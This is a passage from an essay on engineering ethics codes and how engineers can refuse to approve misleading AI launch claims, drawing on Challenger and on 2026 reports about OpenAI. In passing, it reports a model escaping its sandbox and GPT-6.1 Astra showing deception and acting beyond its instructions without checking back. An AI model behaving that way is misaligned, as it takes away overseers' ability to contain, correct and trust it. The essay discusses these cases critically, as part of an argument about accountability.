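Competition adds a further difficulty. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) define a social dilemma as a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals don't because they would lose too much by doing so. An AI developer shares society's interest in ethical products but has a stronger interest in keeping a job. The researchers say that developers who think their own work is unethical often approach them at conferences, and commonly ask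 whether they should risk their jobs over it.

Companies face the same problem. A company that delays a product to test it properly may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that ethical development is sometimes a commercial advantage, but argue that it is clearly a disadvantage in other cases.

How much a developer loses by restraining its public claims depends on the claim. Larkspur's developer would lose very little by deleting "the world's most reliable medical assistant." Reporting average scores when rivals report their best is a greater disadvantage, because an equally good model will look clearly worse than the best of a rival's 27 variants. The developer can explain the difference in a footnote, but leaderboards don't show footnotes. A shared rule that every score must come with the number of attempts would remove most of this disadvantage.

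OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly tests the argument. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a closed testing environment). Competition therefore doesn't make restraint impossible. But the argument predicts that a company that slows down will want its competitors to do the same, and in September Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

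### Refusing as an engineer

The philosopher Michael Davis made the best-known case for codes in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), using the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the cold could make the seals fail. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, supported them at first. A senior executive then told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund changed his mind, and the seven astronauts died the next day.

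Davis regards a code as an agreement among the members of a profession. Each engineer is under pressure to cut corners, and each can resist it more easily if the others will resist too. If an engineer says "I won't do this," a manager can look for somebody with fewer scruples, but an engineer who says "an engineer can't do this" is telling the manager to expect the same answer from the next one. Gotterbarn also saw the SE Code as support for practitioners who refuse and as notice to managers of what is improper to ask, which is the purpose of its clauses on management.

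Punishment isn't central to this account. When ACM revised its own code, the drafters wrote in Communications of the ACM that a code's primary functions are to state a profession's values and its members' commitment to them. The 1992 version named expulsion as the only consequence for a violation, and the drafters replaced that provision with a more flexible section meant to educate as well as punish.

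The agreement works only if enough engineers keep it. Suppose 60% of a company's engineers would refuse to support a misleading claim, and each decides independently. A manager who asks three of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one who will agree. If 95% would refuse, the chance falls to 14%. In the Volkswagen-like scenario, 40% of the professionals were willing to write the cheating software, so the profession seems closer to the first case. Strümke and colleagues want a mandatory licence for developers of riskier systems so that a manager couldn't easily hire a replacement who had never accepted the code.

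Medicine, their model, is less reassuring than they suggest. They write that its codes let doctors refuse unethical work "without the fear of repercussions", although they concede in a footnote that the system isn't foolproof. Grace Pierce, a doctor, cited her oath when she refused work she objected to, and still lost her case against Ortho. The Challenger example also counts partly against their argument, because American engineering codes already put public safety first when the disaster happened in 1986.

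Davis's account is most plausible where an engineer is hard to replace. Larkspur's manager can easily find someone else to approve the announcement, but not someone else who ran the tests. If the evaluator replies that 6.07 rules out the sentence and gives the four scores, the manager can still go ahead, but only by overruling the best-informed person on a written point, which makes the request more awkward.

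Better evidence would come from studying the people who make such requests. Researchers could ask managers to respond to an engineer's refusal. Half would read an objection based on conscience, and half would read the same objection with a clause attached. If the second group withdrew the request more often, Davis would have some support. A company could go further and randomly assign some launch teams to use an approval form that quotes 6.07, then ask outside experts who don't know which teams used it whether the published claims match the logs. Records of disputes in which a clause changed the final wording would also help, but companies rarely publish them.

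### Contracts, names and files

A company can give the SE Code some force without waiting for a professional society or a court, most simply by writing it into employment contracts, as Gotterbarn said some employers had begun to do in 1999. If only the engineer promises to follow the code, the company gains another reason to dismiss junior staff, and nothing prevents it from asking for a misleading claim. The company should therefore also promise not to punish anyone who refuses in good faith to approve a claim and gives a reason in writing. The BART engineers' supporters had to argue that every engineer's contract implied such a promise, and an express one would be much easier to enforce.

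Most companies would understandably hesitate to sign that, because an engineer facing dismissal for poor work could invent an ethical objection. It would help to limit the protection to objections made before publication, and to make clear that the engineer can withhold a signature but can't veto the launch. Few employees can negotiate such terms alone, but specialists in testing frontier models may be able to, because few people can do their job.

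A second rule would record a named engineer's approval of each factual claim in a register, which needn't be public. For "averaged 88% over four runs", the entry would show who compared the figure with the logs and when. If an engineer refuses to approve a claim, the refusal should stay in the register, and a manager who publishes the claim anyway should have to sign it and explain why. This would stop the manager from getting a second engineer's approval and ignoring the first engineer's refusal.

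Named approval could also create scapegoats. An evaluator two years out of university may sign whatever the head of product wants and take the blame later. To reduce that risk, the approver should have access to every run and report to someone who doesn't depend on the launch. Even then, named approval is weaker than the licensed engineer's seal in Missouri, because the company chooses the approver and can choose a more compliant one next time.

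The approval should rest on an evidence file that nobody can alter after publication. OpenAI endorsed something similar for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it called that goal aspirational. If a developer can assemble such a file before continuing to train a model, it can surely assemble a much shorter one before advertising the model as safe.

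A file that only the company reads can become a formality. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The assessment protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors could also compare a sample of launch claims with the test logs. Because they would be there at the company's invitation, it matters whether they can publish a disagreement.

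### A model that missed the bar

The strongest of these rules is a release standard that can stop a launch. The same day OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown what OpenAI viewed as high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had voiced the concerns, and described the decision as a delay. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, said OpenAI was scrapping the release.

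Employees tested a product and found it inadequate, and their company held it back at some commercial cost. The SE Code's clause on approving software is supposed to produce that outcome. But the reports describe a decision made under the company's own safety standards and don't attribute it to the SE Code or any other professional code. Some of the researchers may have felt a professional duty to speak up, but nothing in the coverage shows it.

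OpenAI had reasons for caution besides the sandbox escape. It had faced resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. One decision made under that much scrutiny can't show how the standard would work with less.

The company also writes its own safety standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds. The article put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, so the company was not simply acting for its own convenience. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. Still, a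 company can loosen its own framework shortly before a launch. The SE Code is much vaguer, but an employer cannot amend it.

A standard for a model's behaviour doesn't cover what the marketing department writes about it. GPT-6.1 Astra could have met such a standard and still have had a misleading launch post. Companies could apply a similar rule to the post, withholding each factual claim until its file is complete and an engineer has approved it. This would burden companies far less than holding back a model, because they could remove a claim that fails and still launch. Competition is therefore a weaker excuse for refusing this rule than for refusing to delay a release.

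### What a society can require at its own door

Professional societies can impose conditions of this kind where they control publication. STOC, ACM's annual symposium on the theory of computing, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

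The video is the most interesting requirement for anyone who approves AI claims, because it tests whether a person understands the work, whoever or whatever wrote it. A video can't prove that a theorem is correct, and a confident author can explain a mistake fluently. But an engineer who had to explain on camera where Larkspur's 91% came from would find it hard not to mention the other three runs.

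The STOC committee can apply these rules without investigating or accusing anyone, because a submission without a video is incomplete and can be turned away. To act on a complaint under the ACM Code, ACM has to prove a violation after the event, with evidence that an employer may hold, which helps explain why it investigates only a handful of cases a year. ACM could use STOC's approach for other material it controls. It could require papers that report benchmark scores to state the number of runs, and apply the same rule to sponsors' talks and exhibits at its conferences.

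An AI company writes, approves and publishes launch posts on its own website, and needs nothing from ACM or IEEE to do so.

Buyers are better placed to set conditions because the developer wants something from them. A hospital could refuse to consider Larkspur until it had seen the evidence file and spoken to the engineer who approved the safety claim. Large hospital groups could agree on one set of questions so that small practices wouldn't have to write their own.
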